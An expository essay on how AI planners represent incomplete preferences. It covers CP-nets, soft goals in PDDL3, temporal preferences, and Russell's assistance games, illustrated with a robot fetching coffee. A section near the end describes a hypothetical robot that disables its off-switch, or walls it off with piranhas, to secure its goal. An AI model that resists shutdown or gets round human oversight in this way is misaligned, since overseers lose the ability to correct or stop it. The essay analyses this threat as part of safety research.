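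These statements are still qualitative, and most people can make them without thinking about numbers. They can also contradict the tables. If Harriet said that getting the milk right matters more than which drink she gets, plain tea would have to be better than black coffee, but "coffee over tea" requires the reverse. TCP-nets therefore don't remove the hidden priority of parents over children. Brafman and Domshlak identify a class of *conditionally acyclic* TCP-nets that are always consistent. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that, in general, testing dominance and consistency is PSPACE-complete for TCP-nets too.

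### Letting some things vary

Wilson (2004), in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*, lets the speaker choose what has to stay equal. A statement in his language has the form

u : x > x′ [W].

It means that when u is true, x is better than x′ even if the attributes in W differ between the two outcomes, as long as all the others are the same. If W is empty, this is an ordinary row in a CP-net. If W contains every other attribute, it is the sweeping reading of "fetch me a coffee". If W contains only some of them, Harriet can specify what she would give up to get x.

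Suppose the vase is the heirloom worth 40 points, coffee is worth 10 and the money 3. Harriet could tell Robbie:

- intact vase > broken vase [coffee, money];
- coffee > no coffee [money];
- money kept > money spent [ ].

The vase statement ranks 16 pairs, because it places each of the four outcomes with an intact vase above each of the four with a broken one. The coffee statement ranks another 8 pairs, in which the vase is in the same condition in both outcomes, and the money statement ranks the last 4. Together they rank all 28 pairs, including the one that the importance statements left open.

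Stronger statements are easier to get wrong. If the vase is worth only 4 points, "intact vase > broken vase [coffee, money]" is false, because a broken vase with coffee and the money scores 13 and an intact vase with neither scores 4. Harriet has to consider everything in the brackets before she makes the statement. But the brackets make it clear whether she means "coffee, all else being equal" or "coffee, whatever else changes", while "fetch me a coffee" could mean either.

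Wilson shows that this language keeps several advantages of CP-nets. Simple conditions guarantee consistency, and when they hold, a program can efficiently find the best outcomes and easily put all the outcomes in an order that agrees with the statements. Testing dominance is still PSPACE-complete in general.

### Asking and learning

To fill in the tables, Robbie can ask one question per row if he already knows which attributes affect which, so five questions are enough for the drink, the milk and the cup. If he doesn't, he also has to find the arrows. He can learn that the milk preference depends on the drink by asking about milk once with coffee and once with tea. To prove by direct questioning that it depends on nothing else, he would have to repeat the question in every setting of the other attributes, and ten two-valued attributes have 1,024 settings.

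Koriche and Zanuttini, in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2010), studied how a program can learn a net by asking the user questions. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, in *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), looked for methods that recover the entire net, including its arrows, with as few questions as possible. They calculated the *teaching dimension* of various classes of nets, which is the number of examples a teacher who knows the net would need to identify it. A program that doesn't know the net can't be sure of learning it with fewer questions, and they showed that their methods come close to the best possible.

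People's answers to questions about their preferences aren't always reliable, and Allen, Siler and Goldsmith cite psychologists who distrust direct questioning. A program can learn preferences from people's choices instead, but finding a general CP-net that fits a set of pairwise comparisons is NP-hard. Allen and colleagues therefore concentrate on tree-shaped nets. Their program starts with one tree and makes small changes to improve the fit, so it can still work when some comparisons contradict the rest.

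Shops often have even less information, because a sales record shows what customers bought but not what they turned down. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2024) defines the best net as the one that gives the shortest combined description of the net and the data. This makes a program less likely to add arrows just to explain a few odd purchases. The paper tests the method on a car maker's real sales history, although the learning task is NP-complete.

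Members of a household may have different nets, and finding the best single net to represent them all can take exponential time. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) prove in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* that, for a class of nets that includes all tree-shaped ones, a simple method always comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best result by one natural measure.

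Language models can also obtain preferences from ordinary descriptions. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies this to university courses, though without CP-nets. A student writes a few lines about what she wants, and a model then chooses between sets of courses on her behalf. The prompt instructs the model to first consider the courses in each set, the student's stated preferences, and which courses complement or replace one another. However, the students in the experiments were simulated, and a language model wrote their descriptions from a known utility function. The experiments therefore test how well a model interprets descriptions written by another model, and real students may leave out more.

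A mistake in translating someone's preferences into a CP-net could be hard to notice. Suppose Harriet says, "I love a milky coffee, but I'd sooner have tea than drink it black." A model might record "coffee over tea" and "milk if coffee, none if tea". Each row looks like a fair summary, but they imply that she prefers black coffee to plain tea, which is the opposite of what she said. Robbie could catch the error by asking her about the comparisons that follow from the rows, starting with those that put a parent variable's preference above a child variable's.

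Asking the model to check its own answers may not be enough. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that models give contradictory answers when they judge on a person's behalf, while many systems that use such judgments assume a stable utility function behind them. In a CP-net, contradictory answers could produce a cycle in which a drink is preferred to itself.

A model also has to identify when a person's statements don't settle a question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B on this. The preferences range from complete rankings to partial orders with ties, in problems with 10, 30, 50 and at least 100 agents or items. Some questions have an answer that follows from the stated preferences, and others don't. The example of Harriet's drinks has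 one question of the second kind, because her five rows don't determine whether she would rather have plain tea in a glass or black coffee in a mug.

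## Planners that take preferences

Robbie can act on Harriet's preferences only if his planning program accepts them. A classical planner takes a *hard goal*, which every plan must reach. In the mid-2000s, several research groups built planners that also take *soft goals*, which a plan may leave unmet. These planners use different criteria for the best plan, and most require little or nothing else to be equal when they compare two plans.

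### School first, coffee if possible

In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli describe an agent at home who has to get to school. He would also like coffee, which he can buy only at a nearby Starbucks. Being at school is the hard goal, and having coffee at the end is the wish. Walking straight to school is a valid plan, but going through the Starbucks to buy coffee is better. If he has no money, no plan can include coffee, so he goes to school without it.

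Their language, PP, ranks one plan above another if the first satisfies the wish and the other doesn't. If both satisfy it, or neither does, the plans tie. Both plans have to reach the school, but they can differ in every other way. This is the sweeping reading of "fetch me a coffee", limited to plans that achieve the hard goal. If the nearest coffee were two hundred miles away, a plan with a ten-day detour to get it would still rank above going straight to school, provided it fitted within the maximum plan length.

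A user with several wishes can list them in order of priority. PP then compares two plans by the highest wish on which they differ. Suppose the list for Robbie's four plans is vase, coffee, money. The program gives these wishes weights of 4, 2 and 1, so that each wish outweighs all those below it combined. Buying a coffee (plan A) scores 6, doing nothing (B) scores 5, taking the free coffee and breaking the vase (C) scores 3, and buying a coffee and breaking the vase (D) scores 2.

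Wishes can also go unranked. PP's | operator ranks one plan above another if the first is better on at least one wish and the two tie on any others. For Harriet's three wishes, this means the better plan satisfies every wish the other does, and at least one more. Wellman and Doyle's order includes the same condition but also requires the two outcomes to have the same residual. PP drops that requirement, which amounts to assuming that Harriet is indifferent to everything she hasn't mentioned. It therefore ranks plan A in twelve minutes above plan D in eleven, a pair that Wellman and Doyle leave unranked.

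Son and Pontelli find plans with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that fit a collection of rules. Their rules ensure that each such set describes a plan that reaches the hard goal, and also calculate the plan's weight. The solver then looks for the plan with the highest weight. Son and Pontelli prove that no plan ranks above the one it finds, but the method can miss other plans that nothing ranks above. When the wishes are unranked, the weight is the number of wishes satisfied. A plan that only saves the heirloom vase therefore loses to one that gets the coffee and keeps the money, although PP's definition leaves the two plans unranked.

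Son, Pontelli and Baral, in *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, later defined solutions in a way that avoids this bias. In their system, each wish applies by default unless it conflicts with others. They prove that every solution satisfies a set of wishes that would become impossible to satisfy if any other wish were added. Plans A, B and C are solutions by this test, but D isn't. The language also handles exceptions. For example, a traveller may normally prefer to fly to a conference but will drive if there is no flight on the day and the drive takes at most three hours. Treating her preference for flying as one that holds under normal conditions is closer to Boutilier's approach than to Wellman and Doyle's.

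### Searching in the order of a CP-net

Ronen Brafman and Yuri Chernyavsky stayed closer to "all else being equal" in *Planning with Goal Preferences and Constraints* (2005). The user describes preferences over the final state with a CP-net or a TCP-net. The planner treats the search for a plan of limited length as a constraint problem, in which it must give every variable a value without violating any constraint. It starts with the variables in the net, assigning parents before children and trying each variable's preferred value first.

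With an acyclic CP-net, no other plan within the length limit dominates the first plan found this way. An improving flip changes one variable to a value that its table ranks higher, given the values of its parents. The search has already set the parents when it reaches that variable, and it tries the higher-ranked value first, so it tries the improved outcome before the original one. Any outcome that dominates another can be reached from it by a series of improving flips, so if an achievable outcome dominated the first one found, the search would already have found it.

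The net for Harriet's coffee, money and vase has no arrows, so the planner can take the three variables in any order:

| Search order | First plan found |
|---|---|
| coffee, vase, money | A: buy a coffee |
| vase, coffee, money | A: buy a coffee |
| vase, money, coffee | B: do nothing |
| money, vase, coffee | B: do nothing |
| coffee, money, vase | C: take the free coffee, breaking the vase |
| money, coffee, vase | C: take the free coffee, breaking the vase |

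Plan D never comes first, because A and C both dominate it. The choice among the other three depends on the search order, which acts as a list of priorities that Harriet never gave. A TCP-net lets her restrict the order by stating which attributes matter more.

"All else" covers only the variables in the net. If the net has no variable for time, a ten-day errand ranks equally with a ten-minute errand that ends the same way.

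### A price for each unmet wish

Most planning programs read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long added soft goals in PDDL3, the version for the 2006 International Planning Competition. Keyder and Geffner (2014) explain in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that each soft goal has a weight, which the planner adds as a penalty if the plan fails to achieve the goal. The planner tries to minimise the sum of these penalties and the action costs.

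Suppose there is a penalty of 10 for no coffee and 4 for a broken vase, and that buying coffee costs 3:

| Plan | Action cost | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: buy a coffee | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| B: do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C: take the free coffee, breaking the vase | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D: buy a coffee and break the vase | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Like the fixed bonuses, any penalty above zero is consistent with Wellman and Doyle's definition. With a penalty of 1 for no coffee, doing nothing has the lowest total, at 1, while buying a coffee still costs 3. Harriet's statement that she prefers coffee, all else being equal, fits both versions of the problem, but they lead to different plans.

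The number therefore asserts a good deal that she hasn't said, including that coffee is worth the same whether or not the vase survives.

PDDL3 can relax that assumption, because a penalty can apply to a compound condition. If a walker needs either a map or a phone, a single penalty for having neither means that the second item adds nothing. But such penalties can also stop something from being a goal under Wellman and Doyle's definition. If Robbie's designer adds a penalty of 12 for having coffee while the vase is broken, coffee makes the total 2 points worse whenever the vase is broken, so it is no longer a goal. PDDL3 allows both penalties because it requires only a total to minimise.

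### Turning wishes into ordinary costs

A planner with soft goals seems to have two tasks: it has to decide which wishes to fulfil and find a cheap way to fulfil them. Keyder and Geffner show that a planner without any machinery for soft goals can do both, as long as it handles action costs. They convert the problem as follows:

1. For each soft goal p, add a new hard goal p′, which is false at the start.
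2. Add a free action, *end*, after which the original actions are no longer available.
3. Add an action *collect(p)*, available after *end* if p is true. It makes p′ true at no cost.
4. Add an action *forgo(p)*, available after *end* if p is false. It makes p′ true at a cost equal to the value of p.

Every plan must now make each p′ true, either by fulfilling the wish or by forgoing it at a cost. In plan D, Robbie buys the coffee and breaks the vase, then performs *end*, *collect(coffee)* and *forgo(vase intact)*. The cost is 3 for the coffee plus 4 for the vase, which gives the 7 in the table.

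The proof is short. Let the utility of a plan be the value of the wishes it fulfils minus the cost of its actions. Then

cost of the converted plan = cost of the original actions + value of the unmet wishes
= value of all the wishes − utility of the original plan.

The total value of the wishes is the same for every plan, so the converted plan with the lowest cost comes from the original plan with the highest utility. In Harriet's case the total is 14. Plan A has a utility of 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and a converted cost of 14 − 11 = 3.

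A planner could waste time trying the *collect* and *forgo* actions in different orders, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten wishes, even though the order doesn't affect the cost. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix one order by making each p′ a precondition for dealing with the next wish. For a wish about a compound formula, they add a new fact that zero-cost actions can make true at the end of the plan if the formula holds, and treat that fact as the soft goal. They also extend the idea to conditions that a plan should avoid.

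This conversion removes the soft goals but needs a cost for each forgo action, and Harriet's comparisons don't supply one for *forgo(vase intact)*. If her wishes cover everything she cares about, Robbie could invent positive costs and still be sure of getting an undominated plan. He could find all the undominated plans by trying different sets of costs. Suppose keeping the money is a third wish and only the forgo actions have costs. If he sets a cost of 10 for forgoing each wish that plan A fulfils and 1 for forgoing the remaining wish, A has a total cost of 1, B and C have 10 each, and D has 11. Similar sets of costs produce B and C. Robbie could then let Harriet choose among the three plans, without treating any of the costs as hers.

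### How well the conversion performs

Keyder and Geffner tested the conversion on six sets of 30 problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The planners had to find the best plan within 30 minutes, using at most 2 GB of memory. The table shows how many of the 180 problems each solved:

| Planner family | With explicit soft goals | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 71 | could run on only three of the six sets |
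| HSP\* | 49 | 71 and 78 (two versions) |
| Mips-XXL | 55 | 50 |

The best result after conversion, 78, beats the 71 for Gamer, which won the soft-goal track of the competition. On the three sets where both versions of Gamer ran, Gamer solved 42 problems with soft goals and 47 after conversion. Mips-XXL did slightly worse. Besides the conversion, two things explain the large gain for HSP\*. Its soft-goal version, roughly speaking, worked out the best plan for every possible subset of wishes, and it used a different search algorithm.

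The gap was wider for *satisficing* planners, which look for good plans without having to prove them best. After conversion, LAMA, an ordinary cost-based planner, found or tied for the best plan on 97 of the 110 problems. (Keyder and Geffner give 98 in their text, but their table adds up to 97.) The three planners that handled soft goals directly did so on 34, 10 and 7.

Benton and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2009, when their soft-goal planner did better than a cost-based planner on converted problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute this to the cost-based planner's poor cost estimate, which led it to give up every soft goal, and to the lack of a fixed order for the extra actions. The conversion therefore needs a planner that estimates costs well. The satisficing tests left out problems with numerical preconditions and soft goals that used "or" or quantifiers, so they don't cover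 everything PDDL3 can express.

### More goals than time

In an *oversubscribed* problem, the agent can't achieve all its goals. In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004), David Smith took his examples from NASA, where scientists request more observations than a telescope or a Mars rover has time for. He pointed out that existing planners either found a plan for the whole goal or reported failure. Wellman and Doyle made the same complaint, that dividing states into goal states and all others gives no guidance when no plan succeeds.

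Smith gives each goal a value and looks for a valuable set that fits within the limits on time and resources. His method estimates how much time and resources the goals will take and uses the estimates to set up a simplified route-planning problem, in which a traveller collects as much value as possible before running out of resources. The solution then guides an ordinary planner on which goals to pursue and in what order.

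The time a goal takes can depend on which other goals are pursued, even when the goals' values simply add up. Suppose Robbie has 20 minutes. Fetching coffee takes 15 minutes and is worth 10 points. Posting a letter and collecting a parcel take 12 minutes each and are worth 6 points each, but he can do both in 16 minutes because both are done at the post office. If he starts with the most valuable goal, he fetches the coffee and has no time for anything else. Doing both post office errands in one trip would earn him 12 points.

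Harriet's all-else-equal preferences don't rank these plans, because neither fulfils every wish that the other does. The values do rank them, as the penalties do in PDDL3. A time limit also treats time differently than a penalty does. No plan can take more than 20 minutes, but time used within that limit doesn't affect the ranking, so a plan that takes 16 minutes ties with one that achieves the same goals in 19. If Harriet prefers a shorter wait, all else being equal, she has to add that preference separately.

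### Preferences over whole courses of events

A user may care about how a plan unfolds as well as how it ends. Wellman and Doyle allowed for this by letting an outcome be a whole history of the world. PP has the operators *next*, *until*, *always* and *eventually* from temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. A user can therefore ask that the agent never call a taxi. This differs from asking that no taxi ever be available outside the house, which could fail even if the agent did nothing.

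Son and Pontelli return to the school and coffee example to show how such wishes work. One wish is to use the fastest available transport on every leg of the trip, and the other is to use the cheapest. The first plan is to walk to the coffee shop and then to school, and the second is to walk to the shop and then take a taxi. Only the first plan fulfils the wish for cheap transport, and neither fulfils the wish for speed, because both begin on foot. With the two wishes joined by |, the first plan therefore ranks higher, even though the taxi is faster on the second leg. Each wish is still either fulfilled or not, but it now applies to a sequence of events instead of a final state.

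### Partial orders under uncertainty

In *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu note that earlier work on planning with temporal preferences assumed the user could rank every pair of outcomes. They wanted a planner that could handle missing rankings when actions have uncertain results. They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A plan is then a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions as events unfold.

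*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who has a robot bee to pollinate his tulips, daisies and orchids. The bee's battery is limited, and the weather and a bird may interfere. Tulips have the shortest lives, so Bob most wants the bee to pollinate the tulips and then at least one other type. The worst outcome is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids, or nothing. Between these are two outcomes that he doesn't rank against each other: pollinating only the tulips, and pollinating two types without starting with the tulips.

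The planner keeps track of the bee's progress with a *preference automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as events happen. In a small example from *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025), the state records whether one event has occurred before another. A preference automaton has a partial order over its states, whereas an ordinary automaton of this kind marks some states as successes. The planner pairs each state of the world with a state of the automaton, so it can compare two histories by looking only at where they end.

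It also has to compare probabilities. Rahmani and colleagues use three methods, which agree when the user ranks every pair of outcomes:

- The *strong* order is the stochastic dominance of Robbie's two routes home. It checks every upper set of outcomes.
- The *weak* order checks, for each outcome, the probability of a result at least as good as that one.
- The *weak\** order checks, for each outcome, the probability of avoiding both that outcome and everything ranked at or below it.

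They describe the strong order as conservative, and a small example shows what the others add:

| Result | Risky policy | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| tulips first, then another type | 0.5 | 0 |
| tulips only | 0 | 0.5 |
| two types, not starting with tulips | 0 | 0.5 |
| one other type, or nothing | 0.5 | 0 |

The strong order doesn't rank these policies, because the risky one is more likely to produce the best result and the safe one is certain to avoid the worst. The weak order ranks the risky policy higher because that policy has a 0.5 chance of the best result, compared with 0 for the safe policy, and the two tie on everything else this order compares. The weak\* order ranks the safe policy higher because that policy is certain to avoid the worst result, while the risky policy has only a 0.5 chance of avoiding it, and the two again tie on everything else compared.

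The risky policy has higher expected utility only if the best and worst results together are worth more than the two middle ones together. Bob's ranking doesn't determine whether they are, so choosing one of the weaker orders adds an assumption about how he weighs a chance of the best result against a risk of the worst.

The chosen order compares policies by the probabilities of certain sets, and the planner treats each of these probabilities as a separate objective. It then looks for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, in which no probability can increase unless another decreases. Rahmani and colleagues prove that no other policy dominates such a policy under the chosen order, and they apply the method to a robot moving through a grid. Standard solvers can find a Pareto-optimal policy, although there may be many to choose from.

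Bonet and Geffner (1996), in *Arguing for Decisions*, had taken a simpler approach that needs no exact probabilities. The user ranks goals by priority and labels conditions likely, plausible or unlikely. Suppose someone is curious about a dog that may be aggressive. Avoiding injury matters more than satisfying curiosity, so the program advises against approaching the dog if aggression is plausible. If aggression is unlikely, the program ignores it and recommends approaching. This works for many everyday decisions, but it has the same weakness as Boutilier's rule for crossing the freeway, since it ignores a small chance of a terrible injury. Bonet and Geffner concede that ignoring unlikely possibilities isn't always reasonable.

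### Work from 2025

In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) extend this work to games against an opponent with the opposite preferences. They emphasise that goals need not exclude one another. A cleaning robot may be told to prefer cleaning the living room to the bedroom, but with enough battery it can clean both. Von Wright faced the same difficulty with the woman who could have both a dog and a cat.

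Each player looks for a strategy whose worst result is not dominated, whatever the opponent does. To make the search manageable, Kulkarni and colleagues give each outcome a *rank*. Outcomes that no other outcome beats have rank 0. The program removes these, gives rank 1 to the outcomes that are now unbeaten, and so on. In Bob's garden, the best outcome has rank 0, the two in the middle have rank 1, and the worst has rank 2. The researchers prove that the ranks are enough to find such strategies, and that two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium if both players are risk-averse. They illustrate the method with drone deliveries.

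A rank still can't replace the partial order it came from. With Harriet's three goals, an outcome's rank is the number of goals it fails. Getting only the coffee and the money has rank 1, so it comes ahead of only keeping the vase intact, which has rank 2, even if the vase is an heirloom. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that rank doesn't capture everything in an incomplete preference.

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) avoids missing rankings by arranging goals in tiers of increasing difficulty. In Son and Pontelli's example, the tiers might be reaching school, reaching it with coffee, and reaching it with coffee before the bell. The planner considers every tier throughout, because a goal that is out of reach now may become possible later. If the queue at the coffee shop clears, the agent can aim for the top tier again. Even for a single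 temporal goal, finding a strategy that does as well as possible takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does finding one that is sure to succeed.

Someone still has to supply the preferences. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes how a program can learn a preference automaton from a person's choices between pairs of behaviours. Bob could then express his preferences by choosing between pairs of the bee's flights, without writing any temporal logic.

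### What the planners inherit

Brafman and Chernyavsky's planner most clearly uses the comparative meaning of a goal, because each row of a CP-net states a preference that holds all else being equal. Son and Pontelli discuss CP-nets and Haddawy and Hanks's utility models as related work, but not Wellman and Doyle's 1991 definition. Son and Pontelli's own comparison holds only the hard goal fixed. In the simple case, soft goals with penalties satisfy the 1991 definition, because a sum of positive values always satisfies it. In recent work on temporal goals, Kulkarni and colleagues draw on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the idea of goals that don't exclude one another, but their planner compares histories only by the temporal goals they satisfy.

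These differences matter if the only coffee is two hundred miles away. Suppose an agent must get to school and can either go straight there or spend ten days on a detour for coffee:

| What the user supplies | Which plan ranks higher |
|---|---|
| PP: a wish for coffee | the detour |
| PP: wishes for coffee and for arriving today, unranked | neither |
| CP-net: coffee and arriving today, with no arrows | neither; the search order decides |
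| PDDL3: a penalty of 10 for no coffee and a cost of 1 for each hour of travel | going straight to school |
| temporal goals: "school with coffee" above "school without coffee" | the detour |

A CP-net that covered only coffee would also rank the detour higher, as would a PDDL3 problem with no penalty for travel. Wellman and Doyle's definition would leave the two plans unranked even if the user mentioned only coffee, as long as the description of outcomes included the ten days.

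## What an instruction tells a helpful machine

Wellman and Doyle's agent has goals of its own. Robbie acts for Harriet, so before he can compare plans he has to work out her preferences from what she said. Russell does this in three steps:

1. An order isn't a goal that Robbie must reach at all costs. Harriet gives it to convey something about her preferences, so that he will act on it.
2. At a minimum, Robbie learns that she prefers coffee to no coffee, all else being equal.
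3. If he can get coffee and change nothing else, he should do it, even if he has no idea what she thinks about anything else.

The third step doesn't require weights, probabilities or a list of what Harriet values. Russell expects that machines will always be uncertain about human preferences, so he is glad to find that they can still be useful.

The second step is safest for the circumstances Harriet had in mind. She had no drink when she gave her order at the filling station, but she had plenty of iced tea by the time Robbie came back. If she doesn't want both, coffee no longer improves matters. Her order is therefore weaker evidence of what she wants when Robbie returns than of what she wanted when she gave it.

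The third step almost never applies exactly. Robbie uses some of his battery whenever he crosses a room, and coffee usually costs money, so he can't use the comparison to decide what to do.

### What Harriet must have believed

Russell fills this gap with *pragmatics*, the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. He draws on Paul Grice, a Berkeley philosopher who proposed maxims for inferring such meanings. Robbie can work out what Harriet means from the words of her order, the situation, the fact that she spoke at all, and what she left unsaid.

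When Harriet asks for coffee, Robbie can infer that she wants it and that she believes she can get it nearby at a price she is willing to pay, since otherwise she wouldn't have asked. If he finds coffee at a reasonable price, he can buy it. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away or costs $22, her belief was false, and Russell thinks Robbie should probably go back and tell her.

This adds a fact about trade-offs to the bare comparison. If Harriet expected to pay $4, her order implies that coffee is worth at least $4 to her. Robbie can then infer that she would buy it at $3, but not whether she would buy it at $22. The inference is only as good as his guess about her beliefs. If she has just arrived from abroad and has no idea what coffee costs, he learns much less.

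Reporting back also helps if coffee isn't quite what she wants. In one of Russell's variations, Harriet needs perking up and asks for coffee only because she wrongly thinks the station sells it. Tea or an energy drink might do just as well, and she can say so once she knows there is no coffee.

### Assistance games

Russell doubts that ready-made scripts could cover more than a few common cases, so he wants this behaviour to follow from a general model. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot both act, and the robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences. In the basic version, the human knows her preferences, while the robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does.

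It might seem simpler for the robot to average over the possibilities and treat the average as its goal. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* grants that this works when the robot can learn nothing more, but not when further evidence may arrive. The expensive coffee shows why. Suppose Robbie thinks it could be worth anything from $4 to $30 to Harriet, with every value equally likely, so that the average is $17. The table shows her expected gain in dollars:

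| Price | Buy without asking | Don't buy | Report the price and let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| $10 | 7 | 0 | 7.69 |
| $22 | −5 | 0 | 1.23 |

At $22, a robot that considered only coffee's average value to her would give up. But there is an 8 in 26 chance that coffee is worth more than $22 to her, by $4 on average, so asking gains her 8/26 × 4 = $1.23 on average. If an interruption costs her the equivalent of a dollar, Robbie should buy at $3 or $10 and report back at $22, much as Grice's maxims suggest.

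The human's choices in the game matter too, because she knows that the robot is learning from her. In Russell's smallest example, a paperclip is worth p dollars to Harriet, the human, and a staple is worth 1 − p dollars. Robbie, the robot, initially treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet first can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

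Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55 cents. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. If she did that with Robbie watching, he would make 90 more staples, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. She does better by giving up ten cents to signal that she values the two almost equally. If a paperclip is worth p dollars and a staple 1 − p, making two staples is better only when 92(1 − p) is greater than 51, which means that a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents. By the same reasoning, making two paperclips is better when a paperclip is worth more than 55.4 cents.

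Robbie never learns the exact value of p, but he learns enough to act as he would if he knew it. What he learns from one of her actions depends on the other actions she could have taken, as it did when she ordered coffee.

The method can fail if the robot rules out Harriet's true preferences at the start. If Robbie is sure that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to her, and its real value is 12, he will gradually become certain that it is 25. He can also overlook an entire attribute. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet cares about the climate, and Robbie's list of her possible concerns covers sea level, rainfall and much else, but not the colour of the sky. If turning the sky orange helps with the concerns on the list, he will do it. Russell's remedy is for the robot to allow for attributes that nobody has listed, though in 2019 he knew of no working robot that did so.

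### Fetching coffee and the off-switch

Russell sums up a worry about machines with fixed goals as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Harriet will switch off Robbie the robot on his way to the café, and that nothing else can go wrong. If he just goes, he has a 99 per cent chance of bringing coffee. If he disables his off-switch first, he is certain to bring it. A robot that chooses the plan most likely to reach its goal will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

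The comparative reading removes this reason to disable the switch, provided outcomes include whether the switch works. The two plans then lead to different residuals, so neither stochastically dominates the other. But Robbie has no reason to leave the switch alone either. If outcomes include only the coffee, disabling the switch is again the better plan.

Harriet could add that she prefers a working switch to a disabled one, all else being equal. Robbie's goals would then conflict, because disabling the switch makes coffee more likely. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested a firmer rule, that the robot should fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell objects that a robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He thinks people generally can't write prohibitions that will hold against a sufficiently intelligent machine with an incentive to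 get round them, so the incentive must be removed.

His *off-switch game* shows how uncertainty could remove it. Robbie can book Harriet into an expensive hotel, which may be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and dropping the matter is worth 0. He can also explain his plan and give her the chance to switch him off. There is a 40 per cent chance that she will dislike the hotel and do so. Otherwise the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, so waiting is worth

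0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

If Harriet always decides correctly and waiting does no harm, Robbie doesn't need the probabilities, because letting her decide turns out at least as well as either booking the hotel or dropping it, whatever the hotel is worth to her. A robot that has only a partial order therefore has the same reason to wait as it had to look behind the vase before choosing a plan.

Russell's robot is less inclined to bother Harriet when it is nearly sure what she wants, and less inclined to defer to her when she tends to act against her own interests. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a two-year-old switch it off on the freeway. Once the robot is certain what Harriet will decide, it no longer has an incentive to wait for her, which is dangerous if it is wrong.

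Some people doubt that a capable machine would ever have such a crude goal. The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes an exchange in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that the problem would arise only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them such objectives without safeguards. The post develops this into a better argument. A general-purpose servant has to work out whose coffee to fetch, how much, and whether a downloaded picture of a cup would count. It would be odd if a servant that understood enough to answer these questions correctly then concluded that killing someone on the way was fine.

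A commenter replies that the danger lies in the servant's real objective, which is something like "satisfy requests". It could understand "fetch the coffee" perfectly and still breed a population of people who make easy requests. The commenter seems right to focus on the objective, since knowing what Harriet means doesn't by itself make a machine pursue it. But the post still weakens the coffee example as a picture of a general assistant, because such an assistant would have to treat the order as evidence just to understand it.

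### Two ways to handle what she didn't mention

Side effects raise the same difficulty as the off-switch. If Harriet has mentioned only coffee, a planner that may carry out any undominated plan could still break her vase. A planner that acts only when the result ranks above doing nothing would never break it, but would hardly ever do anything. To be useful, a robot needs a further rule about things nobody mentioned.

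A robot can learn something about people's preferences from the room itself. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually arranged a robot's surroundings to suit themselves before it arrives. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers what people might have done earlier and infers which preferences would have led to the state the robot finds.

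Suppose Harriet has walked past a vase in her narrow hallway 20 times and it is still standing. If she didn't care about it, she would have had a 10 per cent chance of knocking it over each time, and it would have survived with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If she did care, it would certainly have survived. A robot that began with even odds that she cares should now be about 89 per cent sure that she does. After a single walk, it would be only 53 per cent sure.

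Some preferences leave no trace. Shah and colleagues observe that a room reveals little about how people feel about carpets if it would look the same either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that is still pristine even though it offers a way to the goal, so people must have kept off it. The paper treats the state of the room as a choice the human made among possible states, so it counts as evidence just as an order does.

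Shah and colleagues also use the idea to explain why leaving things alone is a sensible default. If people have already arranged a room as they like it, a robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing.

A program can work through every possible past in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares, but not in complex tasks. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a model to estimate what people must have done just before the observed state. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their program reproduced a specific skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body already performing it well. A single state can therefore reveal a lot, but this snapshot came from an ideal performer, whereas the people who use real rooms forget things and run out of time.

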